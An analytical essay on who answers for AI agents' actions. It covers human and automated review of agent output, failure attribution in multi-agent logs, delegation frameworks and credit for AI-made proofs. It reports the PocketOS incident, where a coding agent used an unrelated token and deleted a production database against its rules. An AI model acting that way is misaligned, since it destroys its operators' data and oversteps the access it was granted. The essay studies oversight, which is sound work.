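Planting a known error avoids this difficulty, because the right answer is then the same for every reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

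Anthropic tested auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The company made it the default on its individual and team plans that August.

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring both auto mode and the tester to approve every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A person backing up a good automated check may therefore add very little, at least when clicking through requests in the middle of other work.

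Several limitations weaken the result somewhat. Anthropic ran the study in support of a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent.

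People do better when checking is the task they were given. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 per cent of the planted errors, while objecting to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Reviewers also miss many errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ordinary peer review in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. The problem long predates AI, but AI greatly increases the amount of work to review.

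### When output outgrows review

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (January 2026) argue that this growth eventually leaves no one who can answer for a decision. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their approval as what makes it happen. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the decision does and how it might go wrong well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when an irreversible decision has happened and nobody had both authority and capacity.

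The argument compares G, the number of decisions that need approval each day, with H, the number that people can properly check in a day. AI agents working in parallel can raise G almost without limit, but H grows only as fast as the firm adds reviewers.

Suppose a software firm has five reviewers who each spend four hours a day on reviews. According to Anthropic, a prompt to Claude Code produces 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute. If a typical change takes two prompts, a proper review takes 20 minutes. Each reviewer can then check 12 changes a day, so H is 60.

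| Changes per day (G) | Minutes for each, if reviewers look at all of them | Share they could check properly instead |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 100% |
| 60 | 20 | 100% |
| 300 | 4 | 20% |
| 1,200 | 1 | 5% |

The firm would need 100 reviewers to handle 1,200 changes a day. If it has only five, Romanchuk and Bondar expect approval to become a ritual in which reviewers rely on substitutes for understanding, such as passing automated tests. They describe an orchestrator that counts a task as finished when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks are open, and two confirmations have arrived. All three conditions can be met without anyone running the program. The firm's records then show the same approval whether the reviewer spent 20 minutes on the change or ten seconds, and the reviewer named in them could easily become a moral crumple zone.

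Romanchuk and Bondar describe a sudden change after which checking stops working altogether, but the example doesn't support this. At 300 changes a day, the reviewers could still check 60 properly, a fifth of the total, and approve the rest unchecked. Checking would collapse suddenly only if reviewers spread their time evenly and a four-minute review were worth nothing. They offer no data on where the threshold lies and say their argument doesn't need any, because for any fixed H some value of G is too high. That is true, but it doesn't show how many firms have reached the threshold.

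### Would more automated checks solve it?

Software could do more of the checking. Suppose that 15 of the firm's 300 daily changes (5 per cent) have a serious fault, and that a proper review always finds it. Without an automated check, the reviewers pick 60 changes at random and find 3 of the faults on average, so 12 get through.

If an added check caught 89 per cent of faults (auto mode's rate for dangerous commands) and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of sound changes, it would flag about 42 changes a day. The reviewers could examine all of those and 18 others.

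| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per day | 300 | 300 |
| Changes a person reviews properly | 60 | 60 |
| Serious faults that get through | 12 | About 1.5 |
| Changes that no one has understood | 240 | 240 |

The check removes almost seven-eighths of the faults that would have got through, which is a very good reason to use it. It doesn't change the last row, because the reviewers have no more hours than before. If one of the remaining faults does harm, the person who approved the change can explain it no better than they could have without the check. The reply therefore addresses bad code but doesn't resolve the responsibility vacuum.

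The check also flags more changes than the reviewers can handle once output passes about 430 changes a day, because at these rates it flags about 14 per cent of them. At 1,200 changes a day, it would flag 167, nearly three times the reviewers' capacity.

Romanchuk and Bondar go further and claim that extra checks make the vacuum worse, because each one gives reviewers another easy signal to rely on and they spend less of their limited time on the code itself. A controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives this some support. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews shifted their attention and found more minor problems, but they found neither more nor fewer serious ones and saved no time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the help was wasted than that it did harm. In the example above, the check is useful because it directs the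 reviewers to 42 changes worth reading. It would be harmful if they took the absence of a flag as a reason to stop reading.

The trade-off between effort and accuracy also applies to automated reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts with planted defects. It caught none of the defective drafts when it could look nothing up, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. Someone who sees only that a draft passed can't tell whether the reviewer had one lookup or nine. Lookups cost much less than reviewers' hours, so a firm can fix this if it notices. Whoever sets the number of lookups may be a better person to hold responsible than whoever clicks "approve".

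### Three ways to reassign responsibility

Romanchuk and Bondar think a firm in this position has to choose among three options. One is to limit output to what people can check, which in the example means giving up 240 changes a day. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes teams that do a version of this, limiting how much work their agents do each day so that people can engage with it properly.

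Alternatively, the firm can make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or for the system that produces them. That person could understand how often the check misses a fault, decide how many unflagged changes to sample, and stop the agents if the check started missing more, even though they couldn't explain all 300 changes. This seems the most promising option because the person is responsible for decisions they can understand. The firm has to accept that some faults will get through and that the person in charge will answer for them without having seen them.

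The last option is to let the software approve changes and treat any harm as the organisation's liability. Auto mode comes close to this for single commands, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that this option leaves the vacuum in place for each individual decision and only makes it official.

The wholesaler's finance manager could have read the letters to all forty customers in two hours, at three minutes each. The manager had enough time to understand the café's final demand and the authority to stop it, but never saw it. Romanchuk and Bondar count access to the evidence as part of capacity, so the letter meets their definition of a responsibility vacuum even though G was well below H.

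## How a failure is traced through a chain of AI agents and firms

An engineer could use the wholesaler's session log to trace how the café came to get its final demand, but not to determine who should answer for it. The same question arose after an accident at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. The company's founder and its cloud provider soon agreed on most of what had happened but still disagreed about whose failure it was.

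### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database, the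 live data that the rental firms depended on.

The backups seemed to be gone too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane had made contact. But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later still had no answer about whether recovery was possible. The delay therefore caused much of the harm to the rental firms.

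When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is not reliable evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain itself composes an answer from the text in its context, and that answer may not match the process that produced the action. The rule the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, so deleting a Railway volume violated the rule's purpose but not its wording.

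### What each party contributed

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

| Function | What happened | Whose product or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A credential mismatch interrupts a task in staging | PocketOS |
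| Decision | The agent chooses to delete a volume and looks for a token | Anthropic's model in Cursor's tool |
| Execution | Railway's servers delete the volume on request | Railway |
| Control | Written rules tell the agent to ask first, but the token permits the deletion and nothing delays it | Cursor, PocketOS and Railway |

The model decided to delete the volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything and it was guessing about what the volume held. Cursor supplied the software around the model and, according to Crane, advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems, but none of them stopped this one. Railway carried out the deletion immediately, although deletions made through its website could be undone for 48 hours. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup of its own.

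Two of the facts are in dispute. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that work only in one workspace, project or environment, and concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, but Crane also complained that they don't limit what the holder can do there. A token for managing a live site's domains would presumably have to work in production, so limiting it to one environment might not have saved the database.

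The other dispute is over backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

### A score for causes

The simplest test for a cause is counterfactual. A factor passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. PocketOS would have kept its data if the agent had asked before acting, if the token had worked only for domains, or if Railway had delayed the deletion, so all three factors pass.

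The test fails when something else would have caused the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use a definition for such cases that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Roughly, a factor can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it once we changed some other facts, such as whether Billy threw.

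Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0.

The data loss at PocketOS required the agent's request, the full-access token and the immediate deletion. Removing any one of them would have saved the data without any other change, so k is 0 and each scores 1/(1 + 0) = 1.

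Now suppose two subagents had sent the same deletion request at the same instant. Cancelling either request alone would not change the outcome. The outcome would depend on one request only after we cancelled the other, which is one change. So k is 1, and each request scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

The scores for the three factors at PocketOS add up to 3 and those for the two requests add up to 1, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a vote among eleven people. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive. Each voter then scores 1/6, and the total is 11/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six majority voters scores 1, and the total is 6.

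The Florida jury in the Tesla case had to produce percentages. We could get percentages here by dividing each score by the total, but they would depend on how many factors we split the same accident into. With three factors, Railway gets a third for its immediate deletion. If we list the missing confirmation step separately, and assume that a confirmation step would also have stopped the deletion, Railway has two of the four factors and gets half.

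The score is more useful for choosing repairs, since a 1 marks a place where a single change would have been enough. Railway made one such change within the week. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers now have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its API, the interface that software uses to send it requests. This change didn't require agreement on who was to blame. But the delay helps only if someone notices in time, and it wouldn't reverse a command that emptied the database and left the volume in place.

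The scores also depend on details that only a good log can supply. If one subagent's request had arrived a second after the other's, the volume would already have been gone. The late request would then score 0, like Billy's throw, and the early one would score 1 or 1/2, depending on which imagined changes we accept as reasonable.

Responsibility also depends on which outcome we ask about. PocketOS got its data back, so nobody is responsible for a permanent loss. For the trouble the rental firms had that Saturday, PocketOS's lack of a recent backup also scores 1, because restoring one would have prevented most of it.

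### What each party could have foreseen

People act without knowing all the facts, so Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame for an action is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, a firing squad of ten has one loaded rifle, and nobody knows which it is. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

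Crane says PocketOS had no idea that the token could delete volumes. If so, the company's degree of blame for storing the token is close to 0, even though its degree of responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern also allow a harsher standard, based on what someone should have known. A lawyer might apply it to a doctor who overlooked a well-documented side effect. But Railway's admission that its tokens were confusing makes it harder to say that PocketOS should have known.

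Railway knew what its tokens could do, and it had many customers. Suppose each stored token has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of being used in an agent's mistaken deletion request. A customer who knew this would have a degree of blame of only 0.005. If 1,000 customers have such tokens and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 per cent. A delay on deletions would have prevented all of these accidents, so Railway's degree of blame for some customer's loss is about 0.99. The 0.5 per cent figure is only illustrative, but a provider with many customers should expect accidents even when each customer could reasonably dismiss the risk.

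These definitions don't settle moral responsibility, because they leave out intentions and the alternatives someone had. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) also considers a refinement based on what is normal, since this affects people's judgments about causes. Both Abdelwahab and Crane could use this refinement. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API had always carried out properly authenticated requests immediately, as automated scripts expect, which makes the agent the abnormal element. Crane could reply that Railway's own website delayed deletions, so the API was abnormal because it didn't.

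### Finding the decisive error in a log

To calculate such scores, we need to know how the parts of a system affect one another, but engineers investigating a failure often have only a log. Even thirty steps that could each have gone right or wrong make over a billion combinations. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can read the log and pick out the mistake that caused the failure.

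*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, identifying the agent and the step at fault in each. Each expert was initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

The experts were looking for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if the task would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, everything before it unchanged, and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

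This is a counterfactual test with a tie-break, and its answer can be very different from the one the degree of responsibility gives. Suppose one agent makes a mistake at step 3 and another at step 8, and neither mistake pre-empts the other.

| | Degree of responsibility | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|
| The task fails only because of both mistakes | 1 each | Step 3 |
| Either mistake would be enough | 1/2 each | Step 3 |

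The agent at step 3 gets all the blame in both rows. When the task fails only if both mistakes occur, correcting either one would save it, and the tie-break picks the earlier. When either mistake is enough to cause failure, correcting step 3 saves the task only because the definition assumes that step 8 would then go right. That assumption may be sensible for a developer deciding what to fix first, but it seems an unfair way to divide fault, because the agent at step 8 would have ruined the task anyway.

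The definition also covers only actions in the log. In the PocketOS case, it would probably identify the agent's decision to delete a volume. PocketOS had created the token and Railway had designed its API before the agent started work, so neither company's contribution would count as a step.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of searching the logs, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake and repeated this on the chosen half until one step was left. The dataset has 58 logs from a hand-built team of agents, and the rest come from teams that an algorithm assembled. The table averages the results over both types of system, and over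 runs where the judge was given the correct answer to the task and runs where it was not.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The all-at-once method was the best at finding the agent at fault but did worse than guessing at finding the decisive step. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. They were more reliable across the hand-built team's logs as a whole, where each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. An engineer can use that result to decide which agent to improve, but not to decide who was at fault in a particular accident.

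### Better judges and misleading scores

Those figures are out of date. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested more recent judges on successors to Who&When. One of these, Who&When Pro, consists of successful runs that researchers made fail by planting a single error in each. It contains 12,326 runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). On 311 of them, each 30 steps long, GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 5 found the planted step 56 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for random guessing.

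Judges trained on the answers for these runs scored 99.7 to 100 per cent, but they had learned a shortcut. The way the researchers planted the errors made the agent's recorded reasoning stop at the faulty step, so a judge could find that step by noticing where the reasoning ended. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after that point, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) that attribution on single-agent runs is "nearly saturated".

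In Xu and Gao's tests, the closest comparison to accidents like the one at PocketOS, where no error was planted, is a set of 55 failures from the AFTraj benchmark that agents produced on their own. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5 per cent of them. A trained classifier found it in only 31 per cent, although it had the best score on the whole benchmark, 62 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure for the two language models could easily be ten points higher or lower. None of the models used as judges was among the strongest of late 2026, so accuracy today is probably higher.

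AI judges do much worse when several agents may be at fault. On a benchmark called Aegis, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7 per cent of conversations. On a more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly correct answers, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent and a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2. Floridi's proposal to hold every contributor fully responsible would score about the same on that measure, but it doesn't help anyone find the mistake.

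Researchers define the failure step differently, so more accurate judges wouldn't settle which step to look for. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which no continuation could succeed. Suppose a subagent makes a mistake at step 3, and a reviewing agent could catch it but approves the work at step 8, after which nothing can save the task. Zhang and colleagues would pick step 3, but under this definition the failure is at step 8. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the views of several annotators instead of forcing a single answer, because they can reasonably disagree about what the agents should have done, though a court or an insurer would still have to choose one.

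### Google DeepMind's proposal for delegation

Firms could avoid some of the work of tracing a failure by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes how agents could hand work to one another on those terms. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as tasks.

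Suppose agent A gives a job to agent B, which gives part of it to agent C. B may pass on only the permissions that C's part requires. A token could carry these permissions, and each agent could restrict it further before passing it on. If B's token covers a whole project, for example, B can limit C to reading one folder. C also gets a specification of its role and limits, how often it must report, and how someone will verify the result. If nobody could verify a part, the delegating agent should divide it until someone can verify each piece.

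When A delegates a job to B and B delegates part of it to C, A usually can't observe C directly, so B monitors C and sends A a signed report. A then checks both B's own work and how well B checked C's. The system also keeps a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, so an investigator can trace an action back to the person who started the job. A signature proves who vouched for a report, but not that the report is right. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, signing the handoff notes would not have corrected the ones that described a missing approval as a formality.

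Liability follows the contracts. If A hires B, B subcontracts to C, and C's mistake harms A, then A claims against B, and B claims against C. B can't avoid liability by blaming C. A person at the top of a long chain can't be expected to audit every agent below, so Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They call for stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

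An agent's acceptance of liability is worth little unless money backs it. The proposal has agents put up a financial stake before they start work, and suggests insurance for harm that the other safeguards don't prevent. The stakes would have to be much larger than the one in the paper's sample bid, which is a 50-cent bond on a $5 job.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a later framework, turns similar ideas into rules that access-control software can enforce. The rules can make a delegation expire at a set time, limit how many times agents may pass it on, or require approval from several principals.

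### What the proposal would have changed at PocketOS

The database would have survived if the token had only been able to change domains, and might have survived if the token had expired. But nobody had delegated the token to the agent, which found it in a file. Rules about what one agent may pass to another don't cover a credential that a person has left where an agent can find it, so Railway would have had to build these limits into the token when issuing it.

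PocketOS would also have had to recognise the risk. Tomašev and colleagues allow standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work and reserve short-lived ones for high-stakes work. Managing web domains probably looked routine, and PocketOS didn't know that the token it used for this could also destroy the company's data.

A firebreak would have required someone's approval before the deletion. But by its own account, the agent thought it was deleting a staging volume, and an agent that misjudges what an action will do can also misjudge whether the action needs approval. The written rules already required the agent to ask. It would be safer for Railway to hold every deletion until a person confirmed it, whatever the agent believed. Crane also wants the safeguards in the API and the token system, because a model can disregard written instructions. But people who get too many requests tend to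 approve them without much thought, so Railway would have to reserve confirmation for the few actions that can do serious damage.

The permanent record would have added little, since nobody disputed that the agent had sent the request.

Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the framework, and current standards don't support much of it. They note that MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, gives an agent either full access to a tool or none, with no built-in read-only option. Extra verification also takes time and money, so agents competing on price may skip it. They suggest requiring some checks, such as those on financial transactions, and guaranteeing a minimum level of reliability to users who can't afford more.

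The proposal does not settle how to divide liability in the PocketOS case. A rental firm would claim against PocketOS, which could then claim against Cursor for the agent's request and against Railway for carrying it out. The request and its execution each have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the paper has no rule for dividing a loss between two suppliers of the same customer. Contract terms or liability laws might also block either claim. PocketOS could then have to bear the whole loss, even though it had a fairly good excuse for not knowing what the token could do.

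## Who gets the credit for proofs made by teams of AI agents

People can disagree about who deserves credit for a success, just as they disagreed about who was to blame in the PocketOS dispute. In the second half of 2026, teams of AI agents produced computer-checked proofs of some of the best-known theorems in mathematics, and the companies behind the agents named very different authors for similar work.

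Mathematics is a good place to study credit because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which leaves mainly the question of who made it. The agents write their proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

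### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models rewrote a simplified version of that proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checking was new, but the agents followed a route that people had found decades before. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks the result reveals nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

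Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, started the project to see whether Claude could make any progress. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The project recovered when Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia lab, names Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha as the platform's other builders.

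Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Suppose A follows from B and C. One agent can prove that B and C together imply A while other agents are still working on B and C. Once B and C are also proved, the platform marks A as proved. Any agent can split a hard statement into parts or look up which parts are ready to work on. The finished proof used about 29,500 theorems.

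This method wastes a lot of work if B is false. Lean would reject every attempted proof of B, but the rejections wouldn't show that B was false. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, shows that these checks sometimes failed. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one). Another agent had found the counterexample by computing a case that the first agent had only argued about.

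That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a different lemma. The agent that had approved the lemma rechecked its own reasoning and found that it had cancelled an operation that can give the same output for different inputs. The mistake is like concluding that 2 equals −2 because both square to 4. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the log, so they show how agents caught mistakes but not how often they missed them.

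The agents were also bad at predicting how long work would take. One step they had labelled "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes. Because they proved each statement separately, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of a statement in another file.

People set the goal and wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, but no other mathematics or Lean. Peng occasionally gave the agents priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". When the Prove2Me platform marked the whole theorem as proved, the team recompiled everything outside the platform, because Prove2Me had checked each proof separately and not the whole chain.

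### The same theorem without a researcher

Anthropic later repeated the job without Peng's directions or Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that shared a database and a store of code. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, but not how to do it. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as the earlier run, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

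A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how the lead managed this. We would call its decisions good management if a person had made them. It first divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After about 27 minutes, when the team had proved three statements, the lead postponed 47 that the helpers thought too hard and moved almost all the helpers to the other ten. Later it put about 750 helpers on the hardest part, which one agent had given less than a 1 per cent chance of completion. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks and finished it.

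| Function | August run | Thousand-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Peng's team sets the theorem as the goal | Anthropic supplies a list of statements to prove |
| Decision | Agents plan the steps, and Peng sets some priorities | The lead assigns work, and helpers later create their own subtasks |
| Execution | Dozens of agents write proofs | Helpers write proofs |
| Control | Agents review statements, Lean checks proofs, and people recompile the result | Lean checks proofs, and automated monitors check the agents' actions |

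The second team had a newer model and a better starting point, so its result does not show that Peng's directions never mattered. Anthropic gave the team the final theorem, 59 intermediate statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved. Choosing good intermediate statements is a large part of planning a proof, so the team received some of its direction before the run began.

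Anthropic also set limits on how the agents could organise themselves. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. The agents could decide how to divide the work, but Anthropic had authorised the team, the goal and the tools, unlike with the OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026.

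Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, used a similarly loose structure to formalise the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom told Mehta that the staff imposed a hierarchy but the agents also found tasks for themselves. Such a team needs less supervision, but fewer of its decisions can be traced to a person who might claim credit.

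### Whose names go on the proof

Anthropic's announcement in September presents the Fermat proof as Claude's work and mentions Peng for the platform and the instructions. The post about the second run has five human authors, including Peng, but the agents wrote the proof itself.

Axiom Math made nearly the opposite choice for a comparable project. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it across some 15,000 pages. Axiom says in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents", which put the proof into Lean in 24 days. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 people and no AI system. Four are core contributors, and another, Letong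 Hong, is the principal investigator, the usual title for the head of a laboratory.

Both companies sell or promote AI, so a wish to advertise it doesn't explain the difference. Axiom's staff probably did more of the planning, since they gave the agents a blueprint of the proof at the start. They also had to deal with errors in the published record. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese report, the system found that a proof from 1986 relied on a false claim. The repair used a new theorem, proved in collaboration with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the experts whose work the classification rests on.

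Google DeepMind's agents produced new mathematics in December 2026, when they proved one case, for the prime 5, of a prediction that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. The class group measures how badly it fails, and Cohen and Lenstra predicted what class groups look like on average. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work, and 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) says that he was the only human collaborator. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to the papers, DeepMind's system of agents, Cogentic, generated the arguments.

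Google doesn't always name authors this way. A week earlier, it had attributed six papers to Cogentic, and according to one of them, people only built the system and gave it the first prompt (Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026)). For a proof about covering solid shapes with smaller copies of themselves, a Gemini-based system found the main idea and people simplified the argument. That paper has three human authors, according to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026).

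In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five experts examined it (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). The committee accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited people outside the project whose earlier work the proof relies on.

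| Project | What people did | Who is named |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Chose the goal, built the platform, set some priorities | Claude, with Peng in a supporting role |
| Finite simple groups | Wrote a blueprint, directed the agents, helped repair a gap | 31 people |
| Cohen–Lenstra, for the prime 5 | Pagano guided the agents | Cogentic and Pagano |
| Yang–Mills | Earlier researchers supplied work the proof depends on | OpenAI's model |

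### Rules for authors

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, said in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Journals can still publish an AI tool's work. Five have accepted articles with human authors that include proofs by Axiom's software, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

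A human author still has something to take responsibility for after Lean has checked the proof. OpenAI published a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, as both a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a reader of the paper would learn a different argument from the one the computer checked, and someone should be responsible for that difference.

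Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs, requires contributors to disclose their use of language models, and its rules state that "it is essential that you understand all the content written by an AI". Nobody could honestly claim to understand all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, so it could not go into Mathlib as it stands, even if its style were acceptable.

Another approach is to label each part of a paper. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt marked every paragraph of one paper as human-written or AI-written, with links to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* objects that this takes a lot of time and that the distinction is often unclear, since a person may have written the prompt or corrected the output. Labels would also reveal very little about the Fermat proof, because almost every line would have the same label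 and none would show Peng's most important decision, to move the agents to Prove2Me.

### The achievement gap

Credit for a proof seems to require the right kind of contribution, not just one the proof depended on. The August run depended on Prove2Me, since the attempts without it had failed. But it also depended on the electricity supply, and nobody thinks the power company deserves credit for the theorem.

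In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe an achievement as, roughly, a valuable result that someone brings about through their own effort and skill. When a machine takes over the difficult parts of a job, the result may be just as good, but the person has a weaker claim to have achieved it. If machines do enough of the work, a valuable result may not count as any person's achievement. They call this an achievement gap and treat it as the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap.

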